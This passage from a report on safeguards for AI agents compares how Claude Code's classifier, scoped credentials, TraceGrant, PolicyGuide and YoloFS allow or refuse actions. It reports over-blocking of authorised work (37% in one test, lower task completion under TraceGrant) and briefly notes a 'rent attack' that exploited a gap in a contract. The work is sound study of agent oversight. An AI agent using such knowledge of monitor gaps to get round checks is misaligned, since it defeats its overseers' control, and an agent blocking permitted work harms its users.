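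The classifier, scoped credentials and TraceGrant still allow or refuse one action at a time, but they base each decision partly on the user's request, a list of what the task needs or a record of earlier steps. PolicyGuide does much the same for account changes, though it also intervenes between them. A person judges many steps together only in plan approval and in the final review in YoloFS, and both still rely on other checks for messages and secrets.

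### What the additions cost

How much legitimate work a safeguard blocks depends heavily on the setting. Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in Anthropic's own traffic but 37% of authorised actions in the first test of unstated limits. A block is less disruptive if the agent can find another way to finish. TraceGrant still left some work unfinished, lowering task completion by about five percentage points. It also raised the average time for an AgentDojo task from 23 to 30 seconds.

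Someone also has to write the policies. For auto mode, Anthropic lets administrators list trusted systems, protected environments and the identity an agent should use in the cloud. Until they name that identity, the classifier blocks requests for the host machine's credentials. TraceGrant and PolicyGuide save effort by having a model write the contract or workflow, but people still need to check it. Two annotators prepared reference contracts for 97 TraceGrant tasks and found no generated contract that was too permissive. But the rent attack exploited a detail that a contract had left out. YoloFS needs less preparation because users can add rules as the agent asks for access.

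Most of these systems also depend on another model's judgement, which may be wrong in the same way as the agent's. In their main tests, TraceGrant and PolicyGuide used the same model for the agent and for the contract or workflow check. PolicyGuide's second model adds about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation. Scoped credentials need no model to enforce them, but somebody has to choose the scope. Designers must decide what happens when the checking model fails to answer. Claude Code blocks the action, which can hold up harmless work, while PolicyGuide lets the agent continue without the check.
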